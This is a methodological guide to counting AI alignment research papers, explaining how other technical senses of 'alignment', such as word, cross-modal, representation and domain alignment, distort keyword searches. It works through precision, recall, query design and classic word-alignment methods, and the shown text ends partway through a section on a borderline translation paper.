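# Counting AI alignment research when "alignment" also means word, cross-modal, representation and domain alignment

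## What is being counted, and why the word misleads

Two papers from the second half of 2026 have the word "alignment" in their titles. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is about whether anyone can guarantee that an AI system will do what people intend, and whether such a guarantee would be enough to make AI safe. *OmniAlign* (2026), subtitled "A Unified Multilingual Aligner for Word and Sentence Alignment", is about translation. One of its test items pairs an English sentence with a Chinese version, and the task is to find the Chinese characters that correspond to the word "failure". A search for "alignment" returns both papers, so a count based on that search includes both even though their topics are unrelated.

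AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers, users or society intend. Most surveys define it similarly. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, describe the aim as AI systems that behave in line with human intentions and values. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes behavior, goals and values in its glossary definition. It adds that current work deals almost entirely with behavior, because scientists mostly don't know what goals or values today's systems have, if any.

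*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016 and related uses of the word "alignment" to 2014. By then, other researchers had been using "alignment" as a technical term for more than twenty years.

### The older senses

An older sense of "alignment" is a technical use from a research tradition that predates AI alignment research. Even a paper as new as *OmniAlign* can use the word in an older sense. Four older senses cause most of the confusion in machine learning.

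Word alignment links each word of a sentence to the words that translate it. It goes back to about 1990, when Brown and colleagues published the first experimental results for statistical translation from French to English, according to the review *Machine Translation* (2019). Cross-modal alignment matches items of different kinds, such as images and captions, often by placing both in one shared vector space. It took shape in roughly the early 2010s. Representation alignment is similarity between the internal representations of two systems, or training that increases it. It owes much to neuroscientists who were comparing brain activity in this way by about 2010. Domain alignment makes data from two sources statistically similar so that a model trained on one works on the other. It grew out of work from around the mid-2000s.

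Xiao and Zhu (2026) open the alignment chapter of *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook first posted in January 2025, by noting that the concept is not new in language processing, "but its meaning varies across different domains and over time." They illustrate the traditional meaning with the example of matching words between a Chinese sentence and an English one. They then teach alignment as bringing a model's outputs into line with what people expect of it.

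Researchers still use "alignment" in its older senses, so counters can't rely on a cutoff year to sort most of the papers. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) is a tutorial written mainly for young researchers who may never have learned the older task, and it follows work on that task into the early 2020s. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) has a subtitle that could mislead a careful reader: "Embedding, LLM and Agentic Alignment of Classical Texts and Their Translations". An LLM is a large language model, an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over several steps, and "agentic alignment" sounds like the problem of keeping agents under control. In this study, it means using agents to align texts. The researchers give each agent a classical text and its translation, tell it to match them up, and forbid it to look for an existing answer online.

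The everyday use of "alignment" to mean agreement adds more noise. The Singapore Consensus, which is entirely about AI safety, also says that rival companies and countries have reasons to "find alignment and common interests".

In July 2025, the linguist Mark Liberman searched Google Scholar for the word "alignment" and posted the totals in Language Log's *Alignment*. The search returned 207,000 results for 1990 to 1994, 1.22 million for 2010 to 2014, and only 967,000 for 2020 to 2024, when AI alignment research was growing quickly. These counts are too crude to show a trend. For the decade from 2005, the same search returned more results for "alignment" than for "results", which is hard to believe of the academic literature. But with roughly a million results in the five years before the phrase "AI alignment" caught on, the word clearly has other uses, many of them outside computing, such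 as aligning gene sequences in biology.

### Why anyone counts

People count alignment papers to find out how large the field is, how fast it is growing and who does the work. The best recent counts cover AI safety, a wider category that includes alignment, but they show why the count matters.

In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, estimates that about 45,000 safety-related articles were published from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts people instead and estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022.

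*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers every paper accepted at three large machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It finds that safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of the total) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), with that year's NeurIPS still to come. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers a larger set of venues and reports a rise from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The two report similar shares of accepted papers, with 1.5% in both for 2023 and 6.1% against 6.4% for 2025.

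They agree much less with ETO on the totals. The LessWrong count includes 215 papers from 2019 to 2023, while ETO's includes 45,000 over nearly the same years. Most of that gap comes from the difference in sources, since ETO searches a collection of hundreds of millions of articles. As shares, the figures are much closer, at about 1% and 2%, and ETO's self-described "very broad definition" could explain some of the remaining difference.

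In the LessWrong data, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 involved a known safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text the team could retrieve. The team concludes that most of the growth comes from outside the dedicated safety community, and suggests that funders should worry more about the quality and relevance of research than about the number of papers and researchers.

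The LessWrong team had an LLM read every title and abstract to decide which papers were about safety, and ETO trained a model to recognize safety articles. Neither used a keyword search for this step. The LessWrong team used keywords only afterwards, when it searched the safety papers for the names of organizations and funders and had an LLM check each match. Selecting papers by the word "alignment" alone would have made the field look larger than it is. It would also have distorted growth, possibly making it look too slow. If a search finds 10 target papers and 90 that use the word in older senses one year, then 100 target papers and another 90 older-sense papers a few years later, the field has grown tenfold but the keyword total has not even doubled. Finally, it would have inflated the share of work credited to outsiders, because a paper on matching French words to English ones is unlikely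 to name a safety funder. That would have made the LessWrong team's conclusion look stronger than it was.

### Hits, target papers and the two kinds of error

A hit is a paper that a query returns. A target paper is one that fits the counter's written definition of what to count. A hit that is not a target paper is a false positive. Precision is the percentage of hits that are target papers, and recall is the percentage of all target papers that the query returns.

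Suppose a query returns 100 hits, and the person counting reads them and finds 40 target papers. The query missed another 10 target papers, perhaps because their abstracts use the term "human intent" instead of "alignment".

- Precision is 40 out of 100, or 40%.
- Recall is 40 out of the 50 target papers that exist, or 80%.

The query reported 100 papers, but 60 were false positives and it missed 10 that belonged, so the correct count is 50. The 10 missed papers offset 10 of the false positives, which hides part of the error. A query could return exactly 50 hits and still be wrong about most of them, so a plausible total is weak evidence that a search worked.

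Precision is easier to check than recall, because you can read the papers the query returned. Checking recall requires some way of finding relevant papers that the query didn't return.

### The target has to come first

That example works only if the counter already knows what a target paper is. Even if the counter removed every paper on translation, image captions, internal representations and mismatched datasets, there would still be no single correct count of AI alignment papers.

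A strict target includes only research on preventing AI systems from acting against human intent. A broad target also includes all preference tuning, which means training a model on human or automated judgments of which output is better. Plenty of work fits only the broad target. For example, *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes projects in which annotators choose the best of several machine-written summaries, so that a model can learn to write summaries people like. A paper on such a project fits the broad target but probably not the strict one, because a model that writes a dull summary doesn't clearly act against human intent.

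Suppose the 40 target papers among the earlier 100 hits are those that meet the broad target, and 25 of them are preference tuning with no concern beyond better output. A counter using the strict target keeps the other 15, so precision drops from 40% to 15% on the same hits. If 5 of the 10 missed papers also meet the strict target, recall is 75% and the field has 20 papers instead of 50.

The same thing happens in real data. The LessWrong team sorted its 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics and put 457 of them under "alignment training". Ji and colleagues name robustness and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) among the main objectives of alignment, and adding the LessWrong topics for interpretability and adversarial robustness brings the figure to 1,412. The count triples within one dataset, even though its compilers were not searching for the word "alignment". In *Structuring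 the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, a survey of language processing papers, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) likewise went from 497 papers with an alignment focus to 281 once they required a social angle and text as the medium.

Researchers disagree about more than how wide to draw the circle. Kirk and colleagues found authors using "alignment" for agreement with people's standards, wants, motives, preferences, goals or values, and in some cases for avoiding far-future catastrophe. They compare it to an "empty signifier", a term from political theory for a word that can rally many groups because nobody has fixed its meaning. Jha and colleagues sort the uses into three concepts:

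| Concept | What researchers want to align | What they want it to match |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Measurable behavior of a model | What its developers intend |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in actual use | An outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover avoidance | What a future, very capable AI optimizes for | Any target that does not involve taking over |

The strict target is closest to takeover avoidance, though it also covers present-day systems that disobey. Preference tuning mostly belongs under task reliability. Jha and colleagues put InstructGPT there, the OpenAI work that called language models misaligned when their output was untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. Some researchers use an even narrower definition, calling a system "aligned" only if it is trying to do what its operator wants. That definition excludes work on making such a system more competent.

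These concepts can conflict. Reducing a model's tendency to make things up improves task reliability, but Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about takeover may object to it, because it makes the system more capable without making its aims safer. A broad count can therefore include papers that a reader with the strict target in mind would think make the problem worse, so a rising total would be poor evidence that the problem is getting the attention it needs.

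A target can also be too broad to be useful. Xiao and Zhu treat ordinary fine-tuning on example answers as alignment, and say that even prompting, or writing instructions for a finished model, can be seen as a form of it. By that definition, most papers about adapting a language model to a task would qualify. At its broadest, task reliability even overlaps with the older senses of alignment. Jha and colleagues' examples include aligning a vision model so that it describes images accurately, which is very close to cross-modal alignment. A counter who wants to keep the two problems separate needs a narrower target.

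The two questions behind the table, what is being aligned and to what, make a decent template for a written definition. Unlike "papers about alignment", which answers neither, the following definition answers both, and two people could apply it to the same abstract and usually agree: "A paper counts if its abstract proposes, tests or analyzes a way to keep an AI system from acting against the intent of its developers or users."

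It also helps to record why each hit was rejected. Anyone counting AI alignment research would exclude a paper about translation, but excluding one about preference tuning depends on how strictly the count defines alignment, and someone with a different question may want to put that paper back.

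## Choosing the search terms and the text to search

Turning a definition of alignment research into a search query means choosing a word or phrase, deciding whether other forms of the word should match, and choosing which collection and which parts of each paper to search. The person counting may also require a second word. Ten real papers show how much the wording alone can change the results.

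### Ten titles and four queries

Two of the papers are about word alignment. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) extends the task from sentences to whole documents. *TransAlign* (2025) extracts the links between words from a translation model's encoder, the part that turns a sentence into numbers. The two cross-modal papers deal with human movement. *MRBench* (2026) tests how well systems match movements with written descriptions, and *MoLingo* (He, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) generates movements from descriptions.

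On representation alignment, *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) compares the internal representations of language models with brain scans, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gathers evidence that different systems organize meaning in similar ways. On domain alignment, *An Unsupervised Tensor-Based Domain Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that maps two datasets into a shared mathematical space. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Content Alignment for Hippocampus Segmentation* (2025) alters brain scans from one source to resemble those from another, so that a model trained on the altered scans can outline the hippocampus in scans from the second source.

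The last two, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* and *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023), are about AI alignment. The second asks whether chatbots tuned to be helpful and harmless stay that way when users try to trick them.

The table applies four queries to the titles alone.

| Title | Sense | "alignment" | Stem "align" | "AI alignment" | "alignment" and "human" |
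|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* | Word | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| *TransAlign*: Machine Translation Encoders are Strong Word Aligners, Too | Word | – | Yes | – | – |
| *MRBench*: A Comprehensive Benchmark for Human Motion-Text Retrieval | Cross-modal | – | – | – | – |
| He and colleagues, *MoLingo*: Motion-Language Alignment for Text-to-Human Motion Generation | Cross-modal | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
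| *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* | Representation | – | Yes | – | – |
| *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*: Evidence for and Consequences of Invariant Semantic Structure Across Embedding Modalities | Representation | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| *An Unsupervised Tensor-Based Domain Alignment* | Domain | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Content Alignment for Hippocampus Segmentation* | Domain | Yes | Yes | – | – |
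| Carlini and colleagues, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* | AI alignment | – | Yes | – | – |
| *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* | AI alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| **Hits** | | 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Target papers among them** | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This set illustrates the mechanism and measures nothing. Ten other titles would give other totals.

Searching titles for "alignment" misses the paper by Carlini and colleagues, whose title contains "aligned" instead. The stem "align" finds both target papers, but also seven of the eight others. The phrase "AI alignment" matches none of the others but finds only one of the two target papers. Requiring "human" returns only a paper about animating human bodies, although the word seems a sensible way to find work on human intentions and values.

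### Phrases and how search engines read them

Searching for a phrase such as "AI alignment" usually raises precision, because few papers on translation or image captions contain it. It also lowers recall, because many target papers use other words. For example, Carlini and colleagues use "attempts at alignment" and "adversarial alignment" in their abstract, so the phrase doesn't match there. Adding "value alignment" as an alternative recovers some of the missing papers but also returns irrelevant ones, since management researchers use the term for the fit between employees and their employer.

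Quotation marks also make a large difference to the results. OpenAlex, a general index of scholarly works, treats unquoted words as if "AND" stood between them, according to its *Search* documentation. A search for AI alignment without quotation marks therefore returns any paper that contains both words, however far apart. In November 2021, the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing papers, joined the words within one search term with "OR", according to its *Advanced Search* tips. The same search there would have returned a paper on chess engines that mentions AI but not alignment.

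OpenAlex also offers proximity search as a middle option. Adding ~5 after the quoted phrase lets the words change order or appear a few places apart, so "alignment of AI systems" matches. "AI-based alignment of X-ray images" would match too, so this option loses some of the precision gained by using the phrase.

A minus sign excludes a word in some other search engines, but not in OpenAlex. A search there for "alignment -translation", meant to exclude translation papers, will return papers that contain both words.

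### Exact forms and stems

Stemming cuts a word back to its root, so that "aligned", "aligning" and "aligners" all match. This improves recall, as the table shows, but it also matches the everyday verb, as in "our results align with earlier work", which can appear in a paper on any subject.

In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) warn that research on local problems may struggle for funding "if it does not align with the agendas of better-resourced labs". "Align" has its everyday meaning here, but because the paper is about AI, even a full-text search that requires both "AI" and the stem "align" would return it.

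OpenAlex stems search terms by default, so a search for "possums", the example in its documentation, also finds "possum". If it also reduces "alignment" to "align", anyone who searches for "alignment" is also searching for "align" and "aligned" without knowing it. Running the search both by default and in OpenAlex's exact mode shows how much stemming changes the count.

Stemming doesn't help with prefixes. OpenAlex matches whole words and doesn't allow a wildcard at the start of one, so a search for "alignment" won't find a paper that uses only "misalignment". A search for research on misaligned models has to include that word separately, but it has other meanings too. *Towards Real-world Lens Active Alignment with Unlabeled Data via Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses "misalignment" to mean how far a lens is out of position, which it predicts from an image. It trains the predictor by making simulated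 and real images look statistically alike, which is domain alignment. A paper can therefore match on two unrelated meanings of "alignment" without being about AI alignment.

### Title, abstract, keywords or full text

Searching more text raises recall but usually lowers precision when the search term is as common as "alignment". If abstracts are searched along with titles, the query "alignment" alone finds the paper by Carlini and colleagues. It also finds *MRBench*, whose title matches none of the four queries. The *MRBench* abstract begins with "Human motion-text retrieval" and later mentions "cross-modal alignment", so it also matches the query that requires "human".

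Two people can search different text without noticing, because sites have different default settings. The advanced search on arXiv, where many AI researchers post papers before peer review, covers only titles by default, according to Open Education Alberta's *Searching Preprint Servers*. Users have to switch to "All Fields" to include abstracts. The OpenAlex website searches titles, abstracts and keywords by default.

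Searching OpenAlex titles and abstracts for "antimicrobial resistance" finds 118,920 works, and including the keywords that label each work raises the total to 241,167. The added works include papers that use "antibiotic resistance" instead, papers in other languages and papers with no abstract. Keywords could also help find AI alignment papers that use synonyms, provided that the labels distinguish AI alignment from the other senses of "alignment".

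Authors' keywords are often more specific than their titles, but a search for a single word loses that detail. *Lost in Alignment* (Pallucchini, Malandri and colleagues, 2025) is a survey of ways to match word representations across languages, though its title could pass for that of an essay on AI safety. Its keywords are "Embedding alignment" and "cross-lingual alignment". A person reading them would exclude the paper, but a search for "alignment" would count them as two more matches.

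Bianchini and colleagues measured how much a keyword search of titles, abstracts and author keywords misses for AI research in general. They started with 364 candidate terms and cut the overly generic ones, leaving 203. They then compared the search results with a language model's classifications, which were based on the full text of about 121,500 papers, all from projects that used supercomputers. If the model's classifications are treated as correct, the search had a precision of 79.4% and a recall of 62.1%. It missed 5,312 AI papers and wrongly included 2,254, so its total was 22% too low.

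Searching for "alignment" will probably be less precise than searching for those 203 terms, because most of them, such as "neural network", have fewer unrelated meanings. One of the terms, "image alignment", matched 2,585 papers. Bianchini and colleagues wanted to count AI research, so those papers belong in their count, but they would be false positives in a count of AI alignment research.

Searching full text may improve recall, but it also brings in papers that use "align" as an everyday verb or mention AI alignment only once, in a closing remark. Full text is also often unavailable. Bianchini and colleagues could get it for only 51% of their supercomputing papers, and those papers tended to be newer and were more often free to read. A count based on full text could therefore show growth partly because newer papers are easier to search.

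### Requiring a second word

A second required word can only remove hits, so recall can fall but never rise. Precision rises only if the word is more common among target papers than among false positives. Suppose the original precision is *p*, and the second word appears in a share *a* of the target papers and a share *b* of the false positives. The new precision is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

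The earlier query returned 100 hits, including 40 of the 50 target papers that existed. If "human" appears in 60% of the target papers it found and 40% of the false positives, requiring the word keeps 24 of each. Precision rises from 40% to 50%, while recall drops from 80% to 48%. The new total of 48 is close to the true 50, but again only because the 24 false positives nearly offset the 26 missed papers.

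"Human" is a weak second search word because research on the older senses of alignment often involves people's brains, bodies or judgments. "Language model" is also weak because it appears in the title of the brain-scan paper, and the abstract of *MRBench* mentions captions written by language models. A useful second word would have to be common in AI alignment research and rare in research on the older senses. The only way to find one is to test candidates on papers that someone has already read and sorted.

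### Which collection

The same query performs differently on different collections of papers. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) searched three collections, again for AI research in general, using one list of 104 English and 35 Chinese keywords. On arXiv, where authors assign subject categories and volunteer editors check them, the list had 79% precision and 62% recall. Among papers from 13 leading AI conferences, recall was only 50%. The arXiv figures closely match those of Bianchini and colleagues by coincidence, since the lists, papers and benchmarks all differ.

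A gap like that can distort a comparison. If two collections each held 1,000 target papers, a query with those recall rates would find 620 in one and 500 in the other, so the first would appear to have 24% more research.

A general index gives the broadest coverage but is the hardest to check. The third collection, a merged set of about 72.6 million publications, had no expert labels, so Schoeberl and colleagues could only compare methods, not calculate precision or recall. No other method found 28% of the roughly 2.5 million keyword hits. Those 700,000 or so papers might be errors or AI papers that the other methods missed.

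The collection also determines which false positives to expect for "alignment". The ACL Anthology, an archive of language processing research, has many translation papers, so word alignment should be the main source of false positives there. In arXiv's computer vision category, likely false positives include papers on aligning images with captions and on aligning datasets that differ. A general index adds papers on aligning gene sequences and camera lenses, and a search for the stem "align" will also return papers on the clear plastic aligners that dentists use to straighten teeth.

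Adding up the paper counts for different arXiv categories creates another error, because authors can list one paper in several categories. Systems Mechanobiology warns about this in *arXiv Research Pulse*, a software tutorial on charting arXiv papers. A paper listed under both machine learning and computer vision counts twice unless someone removes the duplicate.

### Ready-made tools

Anyone who counts papers with an existing tool has to accept how that tool groups them. AITopics, an online library of AI news and research, has a tag page that lists Carlini and colleagues' work on attacking aligned chatbots beside work on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. A reader can tell the two apart, but the number of items on the page would be useless as a measure of AI alignment research.

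ArxivLens reports trends in the terms arXiv papers use by matching strings of letters, and warns that it may over-count words with several meanings. "Alignment" is one such word, and its older senses can distort trends as well as totals.

Changing the query partway through a series can also make papers matched only by the new wording look like new research. The Systems Mechanobiology tutorial says that "query wording is part of the measurement" and recommends stating the query and the dates, and starting a new series whenever a phrase changes. Someone who adds "misalignment" in 2026 therefore has to rerun the search for earlier years with that term too.

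## Recognizing word alignment and other matching of paired items

Even a carefully worded query will return some results about matching words in one language to words in another. Most are easy to reject once you know how the technique works and what its researchers measure.

### How word alignment works

*The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) sets out the classic method of word alignment, developed at IBM using French and English records of the Canadian Parliament. In the paper, an alignment is a set of links showing which English word each French word came from. In one example, which pairs "And the program has been implemented" with "Le programme a été mis en application", "program" links to "programme", "implemented" links to all of "mis en application", and "And" links to nothing.

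A six-word English sentence and a seven-word French one have 42 possible links between their words, and therefore 2^42 possible alignments, or about 4.4 trillion. The parliamentary records didn't come with word links, so the IBM team needed a way to learn them from the sentence pairs alone.

Brown and colleagues' simplest method, IBM Model 1, relies on translation probabilities. In their lecture slides *Word-based models*, Haddow and Koehn (2011) write these as t(e|f), the probability that the foreign word *f* translates as the English word *e*. For example, t(house|Haus) is the probability that German "Haus" translates as "house". (Brown and colleagues modeled French words given English ones, so their notation is reversed.) For each foreign word, the probabilities of all its possible English translations add up to 1.

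The model scores an alignment by multiplying the probabilities of its links, regardless of word order. The slides use made-up values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 for the four links between "das Haus ist klein" and "the house is small", which gives about 0.18. The model then scales this product by a constant that depends on the sentence lengths.

With the links in hand, anyone could get the probabilities by counting, and with the probabilities in hand, anyone could work out the likely links. The IBM team had neither. They used expectation-maximization, an algorithm that starts from a guess and improves it in rounds:

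1. Set all the translation probabilities to the same value.
2. In each sentence pair, divide every English word among the foreign words in proportion to the current probabilities. The share of *e* that goes to *f* is t(e|f) divided by the sum of t(e|f′) over all the foreign words f′ in that sentence.
3. Add up the shares across all the pairs. For each foreign word, divide its share of each English word by its total, which gives the new t(e|f).
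4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities settle.

Two pairs, "das Haus / the house" and "das Buch / the book", are enough to show how the model works. The full model includes an empty word for words with no counterpart, but this example omits it to keep the arithmetic short.

In the first round all the probabilities are equal, so each English word is split evenly between the two German words in the same pair. "Das" appears in both pairs, so it gets half of "the" twice, half of "house" and half of "book". "The" makes up 1 of that total of 2, so t(the|das) is 0.5. "Haus" gets half of "the" and half of "house", so t(house|Haus) is also 0.5.

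The second round starts from those values. "The" still splits evenly, because "das" and "Haus" each have a probability of 0.5 of producing it. "House" has a probability of 0.25 from "das" and 0.5 from "Haus", so a third of it goes to "das" and two thirds to "Haus". "Book" splits the same way in the other pair. The counts for "das" are now 1 for "the" and a third each for "house" and "book", which total 5/3. Dividing 1 by 5/3 gives "das" a new probability of 0.6 of producing "the".

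| Translation | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| das → the | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| das → house | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Haus → house | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Haus → the | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

With more rounds, the probabilities of the correct translations approach 1, and more data speeds this up. Haddow and Koehn add a third pair, "ein Buch / a book", and reach 0.64 for t(the|das) after two rounds and 0.75 after three. The extra pair gives "Buch" another English word to align with, so less of "the" goes to "Buch" and more goes to "das".

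Model 1 lets each French word link to one English word or to the empty word, which still allows 7^7, or 823,543, alignments for the sentence about the program. Brown and colleagues made the method scale by rearranging the sum over alignments so that the computation grows only with the number of words. They also proved that Model 1 has a single best solution, so the starting guess hardly matters. Their Models 2 to 5 add what Model 1 leaves out, such as word positions and how many French words each English word tends to produce.

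### Alignment error rate

To score an aligner, researchers compare its links with links that people have drawn by hand. Och and Ney (2003), in *Comparison of Statistical Alignment Models*, asked annotators to mark unambiguous links as sure and debatable ones as possible, with every sure link also counting as possible. If *A* is the set of links the aligner proposes, *S* the sure links and *P* the possible ones, the alignment error rate is

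1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|).

Suppose an aligner outputs 4 links for a sentence with 3 sure links. Two of the 4 are sure, and one more is only possible. The error rate, which is 0 for a perfect alignment, is 1 − (2 + 3) / (4 + 3), or about 0.29. On about 1.5 million sentence pairs from the Canadian Parliament, Och and Ney measured error rates of 25.9% for Model 1 and 8.7% for Model 6, a later refinement.

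In *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, Fraser and Marcu (2007) built French-to-English translation systems from alignments of varying quality and found that alignment error rate explained only 16% of the variation in translation scores. An aligner can get a good error rate by proposing very few links, which leads to poor translations. They recommended that researchers stop using alignment error rate.

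Researchers have kept using alignment error rate, which helps anyone sorting papers. In August 2026, *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* reported reducing the average rate from 0.412 to 0.326. A reader who knew only the newer meaning of "alignment" might mistake this for progress in AI safety. Papers on word aligners often also report precision and recall, but these measure links between words and are unrelated to the precision and recall of a literature search.

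### From word links to attention

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) brought word alignment into neural networks. Earlier neural translators compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and they translated long sentences less well. The new system kept a separate list for each source word. Before the system chose each word of the translation, its "alignment model" scored every source position for relevance. The system turned these scores into weights that add up to 1, then used the weighted average of the lists to choose the word.

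These weights are a soft version of the older links. In French, "the man" becomes "l'homme". A hard link from "the" to "l'" leaves out the noun, which determines whether the article is "le", "la" or "l'". The soft version can put weight on both "the" and "man". On a standard English-to-French test, the system scored 26.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for a comparable network without alignment.

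Bahdanau and colleagues described this as a mechanism of "attention". Attention is now central to large language models, so the systems that AI alignment researchers study build on this translation paper. The paper is still a false positive in a count of AI alignment research. A title search for the stem "align" returns it, as does an abstract search for "alignment", because the abstract mentions "(soft-)alignments".

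### Aligning the word vectors of two languages

Cross-lingual embedding alignment matches whole vocabularies instead of sentences. Word embeddings, also called word vectors, place words with similar uses near each other. A set of vectors trained on English text and another trained on German text have roughly the same shape but different orientations. The task is to rotate one set until it fits over the other.

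If *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the vectors of the *i*-th word pair in a small dictionary, the usual method looks for the matrix *W* that minimizes

Σ ‖*W x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ‖²,

where *W* has to be orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect the map but can't stretch it, so distances and angles between words stay the same. *Cross-Lingual Alignment of Contextual Word Embeddings, with Applications to Zero-shot Dependency Parsing* (2019) credits the linear map to Mikolov and colleagues in 2013 and the orthogonality constraint to Xing and colleagues in 2015. Mathematicians know this as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. It has an exact solution: put the paired vectors into the columns of matrices *X* and *Y*, factor *YX*ᵀ into *UΣV*ᵀ by singular value decomposition, and take *W* = *UV*ᵀ.

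In an invented two-dimensional example, English "dog" is at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0, 1), while German "Hund" is at (0, 1) and "Katze" at (−1, 0). A quarter turn counterclockwise moves both English words onto their translations. The same turn moves "horse" from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6), and the German word nearest to that point is the predicted translation.

*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) presents a method for mapping word vectors from one language to another without an existing bilingual dictionary. The method trains a network to distinguish mapped vectors from real ones in the target language, and adjusts the map until the network no longer can. The best matches then serve as the dictionary for a final Procrustes step. Researchers call the first step adversarial training. The term also appears in work on defending AI models against attacks, so it is weak evidence that a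 paper is about AI safety.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains that Procrustes needs vectors with the same number of dimensions, assumes that a rotation or reflection can relate them, and requires a source of paired words. Despite these limits, *Edeflip* (2025) uses it with a human-made dictionary to translate words between English and Yoruba.

The phrase "multilingual alignment" needs particular care because it could refer to this kind of matching or to making a chatbot refuse harmful requests in every language it supports.

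### New papers in the old sense

Large language models have not made word alignment obsolete. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* asked GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, to produce word links directly. The model did reasonably well on single sentences in some language pairs, with an error rate of 0.185 for English and French, but on whole documents its error rate was above 0.93 for all six pairs. The paper's own method first finds broad matching regions in the two documents, then looks for word links only inside them.

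Newer papers can be harder to recognize because they share so much vocabulary with AI alignment research. *OmniAlign* trains its 0.3-billion-parameter model partly by "supervised fine-tuning on human annotations", and its abstract reports that more fine-tuning "further improves alignment quality". Either phrase could appear in an AI alignment paper, but here the human annotations are links between words. Even "hallucination", which usually means fabricated model output, is weak evidence that a paper is about AI alignment, because researchers list hallucination detection among the uses of word alignment.

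### Other things that researchers match

A search for "alignment" also returns work on several related tasks. Sentence alignment pairs up the sentences of a text and its translation. *MockConf* (2025), a dataset of interpreted speech, notes that this is usually easier than linking words because sentences mostly match one to one and in the same order. Entity alignment finds entries for the same real-world entity in two knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about people, places and things. Sequence alignment in biology lines up DNA or protein sequences to show which stretches correspond. Forced alignment uses a transcript to find when the speaker says each word or sound in a recording. *LLM-ForcedAligner* (2026) does this by inserting empty time slots into the transcript and having a language model fill them in.

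Some of these titles are easy to mistake for AI safety research. *Debate to Align* (2026) is about agents debating which database entries match, as its subtitle, "Reliable Entity Alignment through Two-Stage Multi-Agent Debate", shows. The main title is misleading because having AI systems debate each other is also a proposed safety technique. *Breaking the Reasoning Horizon in Entity Alignment Foundation Models* (2026) is about combining knowledge graphs, although its title contains "reasoning", "alignment" and "foundation models". *Noise-Robust Forced Alignment for Spontaneous Speech* (2026) is less likely to mislead a reader who knows that "forced alignment" means matching a transcript to a recording.

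### What gives these papers away

The abstract usually settles the matter. The table lists useful clues, along with AI alignment papers that might contain the same words.

| Clue in the abstract | Likely sense | Where the clue could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "alignment error rate" | Word alignment | Hardly anywhere |
| "parallel corpus", "parallel corpora" | Word or sentence alignment | Tests of chatbot safety that use translated prompts |
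| "bilingual", "cross-lingual" | Word, sentence or embedding alignment | Work on whether safety training carries over to other languages |
| "knowledge graph", "entity" | Entity alignment | Work on keeping chatbots truthful by giving them a database |
| "genome", "protein" | Sequence alignment | Work on preventing misuse of AI in biology |
| "transcript", "timestamp", "phone" | Forced alignment | Tests of voice assistants |

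These clues are better for deciding which papers to read first than for rejecting papers automatically. They also miss some papers, such as the one by Bahdanau and colleagues, whose abstract contains none of the terms "parallel corpus", "bilingual", "alignment error rate" and "knowledge graph". A counter could add "machine translation" to catch it, but that term would also catch a paper that some counters want to keep.

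### A borderline paper

In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024), Wu, Nagata and colleagues wanted to stop a translation model from leaving out parts of the source text and adding things that weren't there. The model, ALMA-13B, is a language model other researchers had already adapted for translation.

For each source sentence, the team collected a human translation and two machine translations, usually from ChatGPT and the translation service DeepL. A word aligner then gave each translation a coverage score, the percentage of source words linked to at least one word in the translation. The highest-scoring translation became the "chosen" one and the lowest-scoring became the "rejected" one. After dropping pairs with nearly equal scores and other doubtful cases, the team had 20,074 training examples.

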